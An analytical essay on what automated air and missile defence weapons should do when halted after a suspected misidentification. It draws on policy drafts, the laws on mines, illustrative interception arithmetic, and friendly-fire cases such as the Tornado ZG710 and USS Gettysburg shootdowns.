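Here "fail-safe" means handing control to a person. That helps if a crew is at the console, as on a warship. It helps much less with a drone out of radio range, because nobody can take over. Even on the warship, a person aiming by hand may be too slow to stop a missile that is seconds away. The draft therefore makes a request more likely to reach someone who can act on it, but doesn't settle what the weapon should do if no one takes over.

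The records could be more useful, because a person deciding on re-approval needs to know why the weapon chose the wrong target. The draft would also set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, so that a crew could check whether other ships had met the same fault. This would help, since much of the public evidence comes from a few famous accidents. However, the testing office that would have to confirm that weapons work as expected faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

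The Arms Control Association reported in its July/August issue that the provisions faced "an uncertain path" through the full Congress. The House Armed Services Committee had approved a less detailed bill on June 5 that would require the Pentagon to update its own directive, taking into account many of the issues the Senate draft covers. The Senate provisions would become law only if the final enacted bill kept them.

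### International law and the UN talks

The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective. Most states have joined the protocol, but the United States has not. Under this rule, a crew that learns the "missile" on its screen is an airliner must stop its attack. The rule does not cover when the crew may trust its system again, because it applies to one attack at a time.

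Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiaries. An expert group works there by consensus, so one state can block a result. In 2023 the group's members agreed that states should, when necessary, limit the targets a weapon can engage and the duration, area and scale of its operation. They then asked the group to formulate elements of an instrument and report to a review conference in 2026. Drafts from 2024 and 2025, known as the rolling text, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Any resulting instrument will bind only the states that accept it.

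Much of the disagreement has been over the word "control". The Cove, the Australian Army's professional journal, reports that 42 states backed "meaningful human control" in a joint statement to the group in September 2025. Britain's defence ministry has used both "appropriate human oversight" and "meaningful human control", and NATO uses "appropriate levels of judgment and care". The United States prefers "judgment" and, according to Human Rights Watch, has repeatedly objected to "control" in the talks.

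Whether a policy requires human judgement or human control has some bearing on what a halted weapon may do. A commander can exercise judgement in advance by deciding before the mission what the weapon should do if it gets no answer. Control suggests that somebody can still step in. On that stricter reading, a drone that has lost its link is out of control even if its commander planned carefully for the loss, and its fallback would have to exclude further attacks. Neither requirement includes a procedure for the wait itself.

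The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, set out more detailed recommendations in 2021. It called for a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it recommended limits on targets, time, area and the situations in which militaries use them, along with effective human supervision and "timely intervention and deactivation". The word "timely" makes this last recommendation harder to meet than the Pentagon's principle, because it isn't enough for a crew to be able to switch a gun off after it has fired at a friendly jet.

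Deactivation is also the only response in the Red Cross position. This is understandable because the position aims to protect people from the weapon, and its recommended limits would keep many such weapons away from civilians. The position is less useful to an officer whose ship would be defenceless with the gun off.

The United States has put more effort into a text that is not legally binding, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It launched the declaration in 2023, and more than fifty states have endorsed it. These states agree that militaries should be able to respond to unintended behaviour, "for example by disengaging or deactivating deployed systems". The wording closely follows the Pentagon's ethical principle and likewise leaves unclear which of the two to do.

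### Mines that must switch themselves off

The directive excludes mines, but the law on mines requires a built-in fallback with a deadline, which the directive does not. During and after the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, drifting sea mines sank merchant ships uninvolved in the fighting. Governments responded at The Hague in 1907 with Convention VIII, which restricts naval mines that explode on contact. It forbids unanchored mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes must do so when they miss.

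A 1996 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons takes the same approach to anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter over an area. At least 90% of these mines must destroy themselves within 30 days. Each must also have a backup that disables it, such as a battery that runs out, and no more than one mine in a thousand may still work after 120 days.

| Weapon | What triggers the fallback | Deadline |
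| --- | --- | --- |
| Unanchored contact mine (1907) | The person who laid it loses control of it | One hour |
| Anchored contact mine (1907) | It breaks loose from its mooring | At once |
| Torpedo (1907) | It misses its target | At once |
| Scattered anti-personnel mine (1996) | Nothing beyond the passage of time | 30 days to self-destruct; 120 days for the backup |

The limits on scattered mines are an example of a testable fallback. If an army scatters 1,000 mines, up to 100 may still be live after 30 days, but at most one may be live after 120 days. If 100 are live at day 30, the backup has to disable at least 99 of them. It can do this because the battery runs down whether or not the self-destruct mechanism works. The US directive sets no comparable figure for how often a weapon may carry on without an answer.

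The 1996 protocol also lets an army lay anti-personnel mines by hand without self-destruct mechanisms if it fences and marks the area and has soldiers monitor it. Otherwise, the mines must stop working by themselves. An equivalent rule for a halted weapon would let it wait as long as a person is supervising it, and start a countdown once nobody is.

However, an army that the enemy drives out of the area no longer has to guard its mines, and the mines it leaves behind may stay live. The protocol therefore allows a weapon that nobody can control when combat has removed the people who were supposed to watch it. The 1997 Ottawa Treaty is stricter and bans anti-personnel mines for its members, even mines that self-destruct. Its supporters did not regard a timer as an adequate substitute for a person.

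These precedents show that states can agree on a default behavior for weapons that nobody controls any longer, fit it to the type of weapon, and require manufacturers to build it in. They apply best to weapons that move. A loitering munition that has lost its target and its communications link is much like a torpedo that has missed. It has no further use, and the people below it are safer if it becomes inert.

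The comparison with mines fails in several ways for air defence. The mine rules use triggers that a simple device can detect, such as a snapped cable or an elapsed hour, whereas the trigger for a halt is often a suspicion that the weapon has misidentified something. The deadlines are also far too long, since an attack on a ship may be over within minutes of the first launch. Most importantly, the mine rules protect passing ships and civilians from a weapon that has lost most of its military value. A ship's gun may be most valuable during the halt, and the people most at risk if it cannot fire are the ship's own crew. The mine rules also have no provision for reactivating a weapon, while a halted gun has to be able to fire again within seconds of someone's approval.

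## What does holding fire cost in air and missile defence?

How long a halted weapon can safely wait depends mainly on how far away its radar can detect an attack. A missile skimming the sea stays hidden behind the curve of the Earth until it is close, and a ship may then have as little as half a minute to stop it. If the weapon is holding fire, waiting for a person to release it uses up some of that time. The worked example below counts how many shots are lost to this wait, called the pause. Its figures are round and illustrative and don't describe any real weapon.

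### The time budget

A radar's view of a low-flying object depends on the height of both. With heights in metres, the distance in kilometres at which the object first comes into view is roughly

4.12 × (√antenna height + √missile height)

The formula uses 4.12 rather than the 3.57 that plain geometry gives because the lower atmosphere bends radar waves slightly downwards, so a radar can detect targets a little past the visible horizon.

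If the ship's antenna is 20 metres above the water and the missile flies at 5 metres, the missile comes into view at about 27.6 km. At 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, it reaches the ship in 92 seconds. At 900 metres a second, it takes 31 seconds.

The time budget is shorter than the flight time, because the interceptor needs time to fly out. Suppose the interceptor also flies at 900 metres a second and can't hit anything closer than 2 km. While it covers those 2 km, the fast missile covers 2 km as well, so the launch has to happen before the missile is within 4 km. For a missile of speed *v* that the radar first sees at distance *D*, and an interceptor of speed *u* with a minimum range *r*:

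time budget = (*D* − *r* × (1 + *v*/*u*)) / *v*

This comes to about 26 seconds for the fast missile and 83 for the slow one. If the defence needs 8 seconds to classify the track, pick a launcher and fire, the longest pause that still leaves time for one shot is about 18 seconds against the fast missile and 75 against the slow one.

Antenna height greatly affects how long a weapon can wait. A truck-mounted radar with its antenna 5 metres up would detect the same missile at about 18 km, and the longest pause against the fast missile would fall to 8 seconds. A radar aircraft flying at 9,000 metres could detect it about 400 km away, giving more than seven minutes of warning if the aircraft can pass the track to a weapon able to use it.

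### What a pause costs

A defence with enough time fires once, checks whether it hit, and fires again if it missed. We assume that checking and firing again takes 5 seconds.

With no pause, the fast missile is 20.4 km away when the first interceptor launches. The two fly at the same speed, so they meet halfway, at 10.2 km. If the interceptor misses, the missile is 5.7 km away when the second one launches, and they meet at 2.9 km, which leaves no time for a third.

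After a 10-second pause, the first interceptor meets the missile at 5.7 km. If it misses, the missile is about 1.2 km away when the defence is ready to fire again, which is already inside the 2 km limit. After a 20-second pause, even the first interceptor would meet the missile inside that limit, so the defence gets no useful shot.

The interceptor flies three times as fast as the slow missile, so it meets the missile at three-quarters of the distance the missile was at when the interceptor was launched. The defence gets five successive shots with no pause or with a 10-second pause, although after the pause the last shot meets the missile only 2.2 km out. A 30-second pause reduces the number of shots to four.

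Suppose each shot independently has a 0.7 chance of hitting. The leak probability is the chance that every shot misses, which is 0.3 raised to the power of the number of shots.

| Pause | Shots at fast missile | Leak probability | Shots at slow missile | Leak probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2 | 0.09 | 5 | 0.002 |
| 10 seconds | 1 | 0.30 | 5 | 0.002 |
| 20 seconds | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0.008 |
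| 30 seconds | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0.008 |
| 60 seconds | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.09 |

Holding fire raises the risk in steps, because a pause does no harm until it removes a shot. Against the fast missile, the second shot is lost after about 4 seconds and the last one about 14 seconds later. An officer who has already taken 4 seconds can therefore use most of the next 14 without adding to the risk. The deadline for the officer's answer should fall just before one of these steps. A round number such as 20 seconds could be the worst choice, because it comes just after the last shot is lost.

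Each lost shot also raises the leak probability by more than the one before. Losing the fifth shot raises it by about 0.006, losing the second by 0.21, and losing the only shot by 0.7. Waiting therefore adds little risk at the start of a long time budget and a lot at the end of any time budget.

### When shots fail together

Multiplying 0.3 by 0.3 assumes that a second miss is no more likely after a first. That is often wrong, because both interceptors usually depend on the same radar and the same estimate of where the missile is. A jammer that makes one miss will probably make the next miss too.

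If something defeats every shot in one attack out of ten, each shot in the other nine must have a hit probability of about 0.78 to keep the average at 0.7. The leak probability for the fast missile with no pause is then 0.14 instead of 0.09. For the slow missile, a 30-second pause cuts the defence from five shots to four but barely changes the leak probability, which is about 0.10 either way.

This matters more than usual for a halted weapon, because such a shared fault may be what halted it. If the radar is putting tracks in the wrong place, releasing the weapon early may only add shots that would miss. If the radar is fine and somebody gave a wrong command, the first set of figures is closer to the truth.

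The 0.7 is a guess, and armed forces have been badly wrong about such numbers. Early reports from the 1991 Gulf War had the Patriot missile system working almost perfectly. According to Boese, in *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, congressional investigators concluded in 1992 that the strongest evidence supported only about 9% of the reported intercepts. The effect of losing the second of two independent shots isn't very sensitive to such errors. It lowers the chance of stopping the target by the hit chance multiplied by the miss chance, which is 0.21 whether the weapon hits seven times in ten or three times in ten. Losing the only shot lowers that chance by the full hit chance, so a weak weapon gives up much less by holding fire than a good one does.

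A defence can partly make up for a pause by firing two interceptors together. After a 10-second pause, two independent shots at the fast missile would bring the leak probability back down to 0.09. But interceptors fired together probably share more errors than interceptors fired in turn, because nobody can correct errors between shots. Firing together also uses up stock faster, since it always takes two interceptors, while firing in turn takes 1.3 on average because the second is fired only if the first misses.

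In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US forces fired four of their newest Patriot interceptors at two targets and destroyed both. Interceptor stocks are a more serious constraint now. *One minute to impact* (Harding, 2026) reports an estimate that the war with Iran had used 1,200 Patriot interceptors by early June, against American production of about 700 a year. A crew that held fire and planned to compensate for the delay by firing extra missiles might not have them.

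### Ballistic missiles

The horizon hardly limits how early a radar can see a ballistic missile, because the missile climbs high above it. Kuwait City is less than 90 km from Iran. Ignoring air resistance, a missile fired 90 km on the most efficient arc peaks at about 22 km, stays up for about 135 seconds and comes down at over 900 metres a second. A radar near the target could in principle see it for most of the flight.

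In practice, defenders get much less than that. Francis Tusa, a military analyst, told Harding that Kuwait might have as little as 45 seconds to respond to some attacks. In that time the defence has to identify the missile, work out its path and get an interceptor to it. If reacting takes 8 seconds and the interceptor flies for 15, a person has the remaining 22 seconds to decide. That may be enough to approve one shot, but not to investigate the halt.

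Warning time can also shrink during a war. *First the radars, then the rest* (Ynetnews, 2026), which carries an Associated Press analysis of satellite images, counts more than 115 Iranian missile and drone strikes on 26 sites, with early-warning radars among the first targets. Losing such radars reduces *D* in the formula. If the ship in the example first saw the fast missile at 20 km, the longest pause it could allow would fall from 18 seconds to 10. A limit that engineers calculated in peacetime may therefore be too long during a war.

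In TWZ's interview *Retired Patriot Battalion Commander On The Challenges Of Defeating Iran's Barrages* (2026), the retired US colonel David Shank described a partial remedy. If one Patriot battery loses its radar, another battery close enough on the same network can track targets for it. This could also help a halted battery whose own radar is in doubt, and it would give the person deciding on re-approval a second source of tracking data.

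Waiting is easier with ballistic missiles because their path shows early on roughly where they will land, and some need no response. In 2003, according to a US Central Command spokesperson quoted by Boese, Patriots destroyed nine Iraqi missiles and left six others alone because of where they were going to fall. Shank explained the principle as "we're not defending dirt." If all fifteen had come at a battery that was holding fire, its supervisor would have had to approve firing at only nine.

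By July 2026, US forces in the Middle East were also letting some missiles through because interceptors were scarce, an unnamed US official told Turse (2026) in *Iran Has Figured Out How to Overwhelm U.S. Air Defenses*. The official said crews did this only when they judged that the strike would not endanger American lives. Holding fire against selected tracks is thus already an ordinary wartime decision. But it depends on reliably predicting the impact point, and a halted battery may no longer be able to predict that point with confidence. The official also said some Iranian missiles can be steered in flight, so an early prediction may be wrong even when the radar is working perfectly.

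### Salvos and slow drones

A pause lets more missiles through when many arrive together. If ten fast missiles cross the horizon at once and the ship can engage all ten, then based on the leak probabilities in the table, about one gets through with no pause, three after a 10-second pause and all ten after a 20-second pause.

Most defences can guide only a limited number of interceptors at a time. Suppose the ship can guide four. Without a pause it has time for two rounds, which gives it only eight shots against the ten missiles, and on average about 4.4 get through. After a 10-second pause it has time for only one round, and about 7.2 get through.

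Even a very good defence will let something through if the raid is big enough. To have an even chance of stopping all 30 weapons in a raid, it has to keep each weapon's chance of getting through down to about 2.3%. In early June 2026, Iran aimed 30 drones and missiles at Kuwait, and at least one drone got through. It hit a terminal at the international airport, killing one person and injuring 63.

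The United Arab Emirates, the best-defended Gulf state, had a similar experience on a larger scale. *Iran conflict 2026* (Binnie, 2026) gives the Emirati defence ministry's figures for 28 February, the first day of the war. The country detected 137 ballistic missiles and intercepted all but five, which fell in the sea. It also detected 209 drones and intercepted 195. These are the defender's own numbers, and some of the 14 remaining drones also fell in the sea, but the drones, which were the slowest weapons, still got past the interceptors more often than the missiles did.

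If speed were the only factor, drones would be the easiest targets to hold fire on. A drone that flies at 50 metres a second and comes into view at 27.6 km gives the ship in the example a time budget of more than eight minutes. A person could look at the track, ask another ship about it and still have time for several shots.

The drone is hard to detect that early, which Shank attributes to its radar cross-section, a measure of how strongly an object reflects radar. A radar that isn't set to detect objects of that size and speed won't pick it up. If the radar first detects the drone at 5 km, the time budget is 58 seconds, less than for the slow missile. Adding sensors would therefore do more to allow time for a pause against drones than adding interceptors.

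According to Turse's source, Iran overwhelmed American defences by attacking with drones and ballistic missiles together. During a halt, an operator approving shots one at a time may be dealing with a drone that is five minutes away when a missile appears that leaves 45 seconds to respond. An approval queue for a halted weapon should therefore put the track with the least time left first, regardless of arrival order.

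### USS Stark

The calculation assumes that the weapon fires within seconds of a person releasing it. On the frigate USS Stark, which an Iraqi jet hit with two Exocet missiles on 17 May 1987, several other things would have had to happen before a weapon could fire.

The U.S. Navy's formal investigation, released with parts blacked out (U.S. Navy, 2018), found that the USS Stark's Phalanx gun was on standby throughout the attack. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's article, however, the crew switched it to standby at about 21:08, and the captain said he had it in a manual mode, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark's Failure to Detect Missile*. The technician who operated the gun had left for the toilet at about 20:50 and wasn't back when the missiles hit. The weapons control officer's post was also unstaffed, and when the duty officer ordered someone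 to fill it, the ship's second-in-command was sitting in the seat and had to get up.

The rest of the defence followed the same pattern. A sailor had to go on deck to arm the launchers for chaff, the metallic strips that confuse a missile's radar, which took about 45 seconds. A lookout's warning of an incoming missile reached the bridge but not the officer running the fight. The ship never turned to give its weapons a clear field of fire. It fired nothing, although it also had anti-aircraft missiles and a 76 mm gun.

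Nobody had ordered the crew to hold fire. Their standing orders read, "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack." They had plenty of warning about the aircraft, though not about the missiles. A radar plane was tracking the jet, another ship was reporting its position every few minutes, and the captain had told the duty officer almost an hour earlier to watch it closely. The crew prepared nothing in that time, which left them about two minutes between the first launch and the first hit.

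In the example, any preparation the crew leaves until after approval delays firing as much as a longer pause would. If switching modes and calling back an operator takes 30 seconds, the ship loses every shot at the fast missile even if the officer approves at once. A halted gun should therefore stay crewed, switched on and aimed, and the ship should keep turning to give it a clear view, so that the gun needs only a person's approval to fire.

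The standby setting can't be blamed for all 37 deaths, because the gun might not have worked in any mode. It had intermittently failed a routine test, and investigators later traced the fault to a badly connected wire. The captain knew about the problem but understood that the gun would still work in a battle setting, so he didn't report it to higher command. The crew had not test-fired the gun since 22 March.

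The investigation also shows that a leak probability is a poor measure of damage. The first missile failed to explode but did more harm than the second because it carried its burning fuel further into the ship.

### INS Hanit

The attack on the Israeli corvette Hanit is closer to a case of deliberately holding fire. On 14 July 2006, a missile that Hezbollah launched from the shore hit the ship off Lebanon and killed four sailors. According to The Jerusalem Post, the Hanit was one of Israel's most advanced warships and had anti-missile missiles and a system for jamming incoming missiles.

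Greenberg, in *Inquiry*, reported at the time that an initial inquiry found the crew had turned off the ship's automatic interception system because Israeli aircraft were flying in the area. The final military inquiry found that an officer had switched off some of the defences about an hour before the attack without telling the captain, according to Greenberg's *Ship crew didn't realize missile threat*. The officer may have done this to protect the aircraft, which would make the two findings consistent. The navy had also assessed that there was no missile threat in the area, and its commander said this explained the officer's decision.

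The same inquiry found that one of the main radars the ship used to identify aircraft and missiles was malfunctioning. The radar still worked to some extent, and the crew didn't report the fault to the captain, so he was relying on a defence with two weaknesses he didn't know about. Switching off automatic fire to protect friendly aircraft can be sensible, but it is much more dangerous if the person responsible for the ship doesn't know about it, or if automatic fire stays off long after people have stopped thinking about it.

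Whether the systems would have saved the ship is disputed. The navy's commander, David Ben Ba'ashat, concluded that the missile would have hit anyway. The crews of two nearby ships had seen the launch and mistaken the missile for an Israeli aircraft. If Hanit's crew had labelled it the same way, an automatic system that relied on the label would not have fired. His argument is plausible, but he was defending his own service, and a system that relied on speed and course might have fired regardless of the label.

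Admiralty Trilogy's *Hanit Analysis*, a technical reconstruction, concludes that the missile came from directly astern and probably clipped a safety railing, which tipped it into a crane just above the deck. A direct hit would have crippled the ship.

The Stark and Hanit cases don't clearly show how much harm holding fire does, because Stark's gun may never have detected the missiles and Hanit's radar was faulty. They are also a biased sample, because navies investigate ships that missiles hit, but not the many hours that other ships spend on standby without incident. Mistaken identifications are most likely when the sky is crowded, which in wartime often means during a raid. A ten-minute halt is therefore much more likely to overlap with an attack than it would be if attacks came at random about once a day, when the chance would be roughly 1 in 144.

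Officers on both ships were disciplined for failing to act. The Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers* reports that the Stark's captain and duty officer were reprimanded and left the Navy. Israel's chief of staff reprimanded the officers involved with Hanit but kept them in the service, Katz reported in *Halutz won't oust Navy officers*. An officer supervising a halted gun will know of such cases and may therefore release it too early, endangering any friendly aircraft nearby.

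### A mile from USS Gravely

The destroyer USS Gravely is a better example of the value of a last line of defence that is switched on. On 30 January 2024, Houthi forces fired one anti-ship cruise missile towards the Red Sea, and the Gravely shot it down without damage or injuries, according to CENTCOM (2024), the US command for the Middle East. CENTCOM's statement doesn't mention how close the missile came, but officials told CNN that the Phalanx gun had stopped it about a mile away. A senior defence official confirmed the gun's role in Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024).

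Tollast (2024), in *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact*, gives a speed of around 1,100 km/h for one type of Houthi cruise missile. If the intercepted missile was of that type, it was five or six seconds from the ship. The Phalanx gun can fire up to 4,500 rounds a minute, or 75 a second (Lendon, *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship*). A gun that had waited five seconds for permission would have fired too late.

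Until then, American destroyers in the area had stopped such missiles at eight miles or more, according to an official quoted by CNN and cited in The War Zone. At the same speed, a missile covers eight miles in about 42 seconds. The Gravely therefore lost most of its usual margin before the gun fired, and the defence official declined to explain why. A single success doesn't establish how often the gun would work.

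### Holding one layer while another fires

Halting one weapon need not halt a ship's whole defence. Suppose the ship in the worked example also has a close-in gun with a 0.5 chance of stopping any missile that gets past the interceptors, and that the gun's failures are independent of theirs. The leak probabilities for the fast missile would be as follows.

| Interceptors | Gun | Leak probability |
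| --- | --- | --- |
| Fire at once | Fires | 0.045 |
| Fire at once | Holds fire | 0.09 |
| Pause 10 seconds | Fires | 0.15 |
| Pause 20 seconds | Fires | 0.5 |
| Pause 20 seconds | Holds fire | 1 |

Halting only the gun adds little risk here. Halting only the interceptors for 20 seconds adds a lot, but half as much as halting everything. Against the slow missile, if the interceptors pause for 20 seconds and the gun stays on, the chance of the missile getting through is only about 0.004, which most commanders would surely accept for a chance to check an identification.

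The two layers also differ in whom they might hit by mistake. An interceptor can reach friendly aircraft many kilometres away, while the gun reaches only about a mile, where there are usually fewer of them. After a mistaken identification at long range, the natural step is to hold the interceptors and leave the gun on. That protects the distant aircraft but puts the people on board at greater risk, because the interceptors provide more of the ship's defence.

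All this assumes that the two layers don't share the fault. Phalanx does its own tracking, so a mistake in the ship's main combat system won't necessarily spread to it. Two batteries that take their tracks from the same network are much less independent.

On land, there may be no second layer of defence. Williams, a US Air Force lieutenant, writes in the essay *No Base is Safe* that current American joint doctrine calls for "layered, overlapping, and complementary" defences but doesn't settle who commands them when air units disperse to small airfields. The Air Force has no ground units of its own that can shoot down cruise missiles at these airfields, so an airfield might depend on a single Army unit. If that unit holds fire, there may be no other unit to cover for it, or nobody with clear authority to send one.

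Kuwait's airport had Patriot batteries nearby when the drone hit the terminal. A missile expert at the defence publisher Janes told Harding that short-range defences against drones always have gaps. Some positions had less protection. After an attack in Kuwait early in the war killed six American troops, members of Congress quoted a service member who put the site's protection against drones in "the 'none' category".

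## Does a self-defence-only mode prevent mistaken shots?

A self-defence-only mode would prevent some mistaken shots, because the halted weapon would no longer fire at distant aircraft that threaten nobody. It could still fire when its crew's lives depended on it. It might do so by mistake, because it recognises an attack with the same radar and software that gave somebody a reason to halt it. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery in Kuwait fired in self-defence at a British jet it had mistaken for a missile.

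### Tornado ZG710

The jet was ZG710, a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq as the second of a pair. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF's board of inquiry, the aircraft had just begun descending towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait when the Patriot missile hit it at about 18,000 feet, at 02:48 local time on 23 March. The pilot and navigator died instantly.

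The battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its radar picked up the Tornado. On the crew's screen, the aircraft appeared as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar signals, coming straight at the battery. The crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply. The radar track now met every criterion for an anti-radiation missile, and the crew fired. The board found that they had complied with the self-defence rules in force.

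Those criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a Tornado descending to land met them. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

The IFF check had problems on both the aircraft and the battery. The Tornado's transponder, which answers IFF queries, had a fault the airmen didn't know about, most likely a loss of power. Ground crew had successfully tested the encrypted channel, Mode 4, before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the mission. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted channel, Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded its codes. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, but they would have helped only if the transponder could still answer on Mode 1. A complete loss of power would have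 disabled both channels.

The crew also couldn't see anyone else's radar picture. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they reached headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought a crew with a wider picture would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed. The Cove adds that the other Tornado's IFF was working, so knowing the two were flying together would have been a strong clue that both were friendly.

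The board's most useful finding for a halted weapon is that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed if the crew had waited. The crew had about a minute to decide, and the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. A crew that fears a radar-homing missile can switch its radar off instead of firing, but this battery was there to detect ballistic missiles and could not have done so with its radar off.

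### What the accounts disagree about

The Cove reports that three minutes passed between the system classifying the Tornado as a missile and the Patriot destroying it. It also repeats the board's figure of about one minute for the crew to decide. Both could be right if the crew spent part of the three minutes checking the track and the interceptor's flight took some of the rest, but neither account breaks the time down. At 250 metres a second, a plausible speed for a descending jet, the Tornado would have covered 15 km in one minute and 45 km in three. The crew might have had time to ask headquarters through the neighbouring battery in three minutes, but probably not in one.

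The accounts also describe the battery's authority differently. The Ministry of Defence's summary says the battery was there to protect ground troops from missiles and could also fire in self-defence, but it names no weapons control status. The Cove reports that the battery was under weapons tight and argues that this was too permissive for a crew without a full picture. A stricter status is generally sensible for such a crew, but it would not have saved ZG710. Weapons hold still allows fire in self-defence, so it would have permitted the same shot, because the screen showed a missile heading for the battery.

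The American account is much narrower. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that CENTCOM found no negligence by the crew, concluded that they had fired in "perceived self-defense", and attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's failed transponder. The British board listed the transponder as one of eight contributory factors, five of which concerned the battery, its software, its training or its rules.

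An officer deciding whether to re-approve the weapon would need to know whether the transponder was the whole cause. If it was, the battery was sound and could resume at once. If the classification criteria were also at fault, the next aircraft to descend towards the base with a dead transponder would be in the same danger. The officer would learn little by asking whether the crew and the system had followed the rules, because they had.

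### Why the error gets through

A self-defence-only mode, like a weapons control status, changes which labels permit a shot but not how the software assigns them. It prevents a mistaken shot when the wrong label does not describe an attack, for instance when the software mistakes a friendly jet for an enemy bomber flying away. The mode still permits the shot if the software labels the jet an anti-radiation missile, because that label describes an attack.

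Suppose 1,000 friendly aircraft pass a battery during a hypothetical campaign. The software mislabels 20 of them as enemy aircraft that aren't attacking and 5 as incoming missiles. If the battery fires at everything labelled hostile, it shoots at 25 friendly aircraft. In self-defence-only mode, it shoots at only the 5 labelled as missiles.

After a halt, however, the proportions may be quite different. If the crew halted the battery because it mistook a jet for a missile, they know the fault can cause that error. Suppose the fault raises the number of friendly jets labelled as missiles from 5 to 30, and 10 real missiles also arrive. The battery would then fire 40 times in self-defence, and 30 of those shots would be at friendly jets. Self-defence-only mode works best after an error it can filter out, such as a shot at an aircraft that the system wrongly labelled as an enemy bomber but did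 not label as an attacker.

The share of mistaken shots also depends on how many real attackers there are. In the example without the fault, 5 of the 15 self-defence shots are mistakes. If the attack ends and the friendly aircraft keep coming, every further self-defence shot will be a mistake, although the software is no worse than before. This situation is common because aircraft return to base after a raid.

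Friendly aircraft returning home also behave rather like attackers, because they descend towards the place the weapon is defending. ZG710 was descending to the base when the Patriot hit it, and the jets that USS Gettysburg fired at were approaching their carrier. A rule that treats "closing and descending" as signs of attack will therefore tend to cause mistakes where friendly traffic is heaviest.

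A crew can catch such errors only if it is prepared to doubt the label. The Cove cites a US Army lesson that a highly automated system with poorly trained operators can be, in effect, fully automated. The Patriot crew in 2003 had trained on generic threats and had little practice at spotting false alarms. Keeping people at the console during a halt therefore adds less protection than it seems to, unless their training covers the system's typical mistakes.

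### USS Gettysburg

The cruiser Gettysburg had fought off a real attack shortly before it fired at two friendly jets in December 2024. Its strike group had shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, a US official said in The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*. More drones were reportedly in the air.

*Five minutes of chaos* reports that the cruiser's crew believed all friendly aircraft had landed. Two F/A-18 Super Hornets were still on their way to the carrier Harry S. Truman, and the system showed them as "unknown" instead of "friendly". The crew mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles.

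Several sources of information were unreliable at once. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the cruiser's IFF failed intermittently without the people on watch knowing. Link 16, the data link that shares aircraft positions, had been dropping out for weeks. Because its own helicopter was landing, the ship had reduced its main radar's coverage until shortly before the shots. The radar plane overhead also had problems.

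The first missile destroyed a Super Hornet that was working as a tanker, and its crew of two ejected. Another Super Hornet, which had just taken fuel from the tanker, was about a minute behind it. Its crew saw the explosion, then saw the cruiser launch another missile, which turned towards them. The pilot lit the afterburners and delayed ejecting. The missile's motor burned out, and it passed one or two plane-lengths behind the jet, close enough to shake it, before falling into the sea. The jet landed safely.

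This second shot is the closest the case comes to a test of self-defence-only mode. If someone had halted the cruiser's missiles as soon as the first jet was hit, a self-defence-only fallback would still have permitted the second shot, because the other jet carried the same wrong label. Holding fire would have prevented the shot if the halt took effect before the launch, which may have come less than a minute after the first hit. Stopping a missile already in the air would have needed a separate order.

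The cruiser's role as an escort makes this harder to fix. A mode that protected only the cruiser might have ignored a track heading for the carrier, but the cruiser's job was to protect the carrier. A useful self-defence mode for an escort has to cover the ships around it, and when one of them is a carrier, friendly jets fly towards it throughout the day.

A self-defence-only mode might have helped if the crew had fired only because the jets were "unknown". Station HYPO's blog commentary *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* argues that with the strike group under attack, its ships had to destroy anything they had not positively identified as friendly. If so, a stricter rule would have removed some dangerous permissions, but it wouldn't have blocked these two shots, because the crew believed the jets were missiles.

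Investigators held the commanding officer responsible for the decision to shoot, which they concluded was wrong given the information available to him. They did not describe a machine that fired by itself. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes their finding that watchstanders across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the incident. They also found that the admiral in charge of the group should have stopped the second shot.

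Before the findings came out, Steven Wills, a former naval officer, told the American Homefront Project (2025) that the cause might be a computer problem, an electrical problem, a human problem or a mixture. It turned out to be a mixture. Software flaws in Aegis, the ship's combat system, helped to produce the false picture, and people decided to fire on it. The flaws affected IFF on other ships as well, and the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies since the incident. An automatic self-defence mode working from the same picture would probably have fired too, and it might also have fired at the third jet, which the crew targeted but left alone.

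### Kuwait, March 2026

On 2 March 2026, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences during a battle that included Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely.

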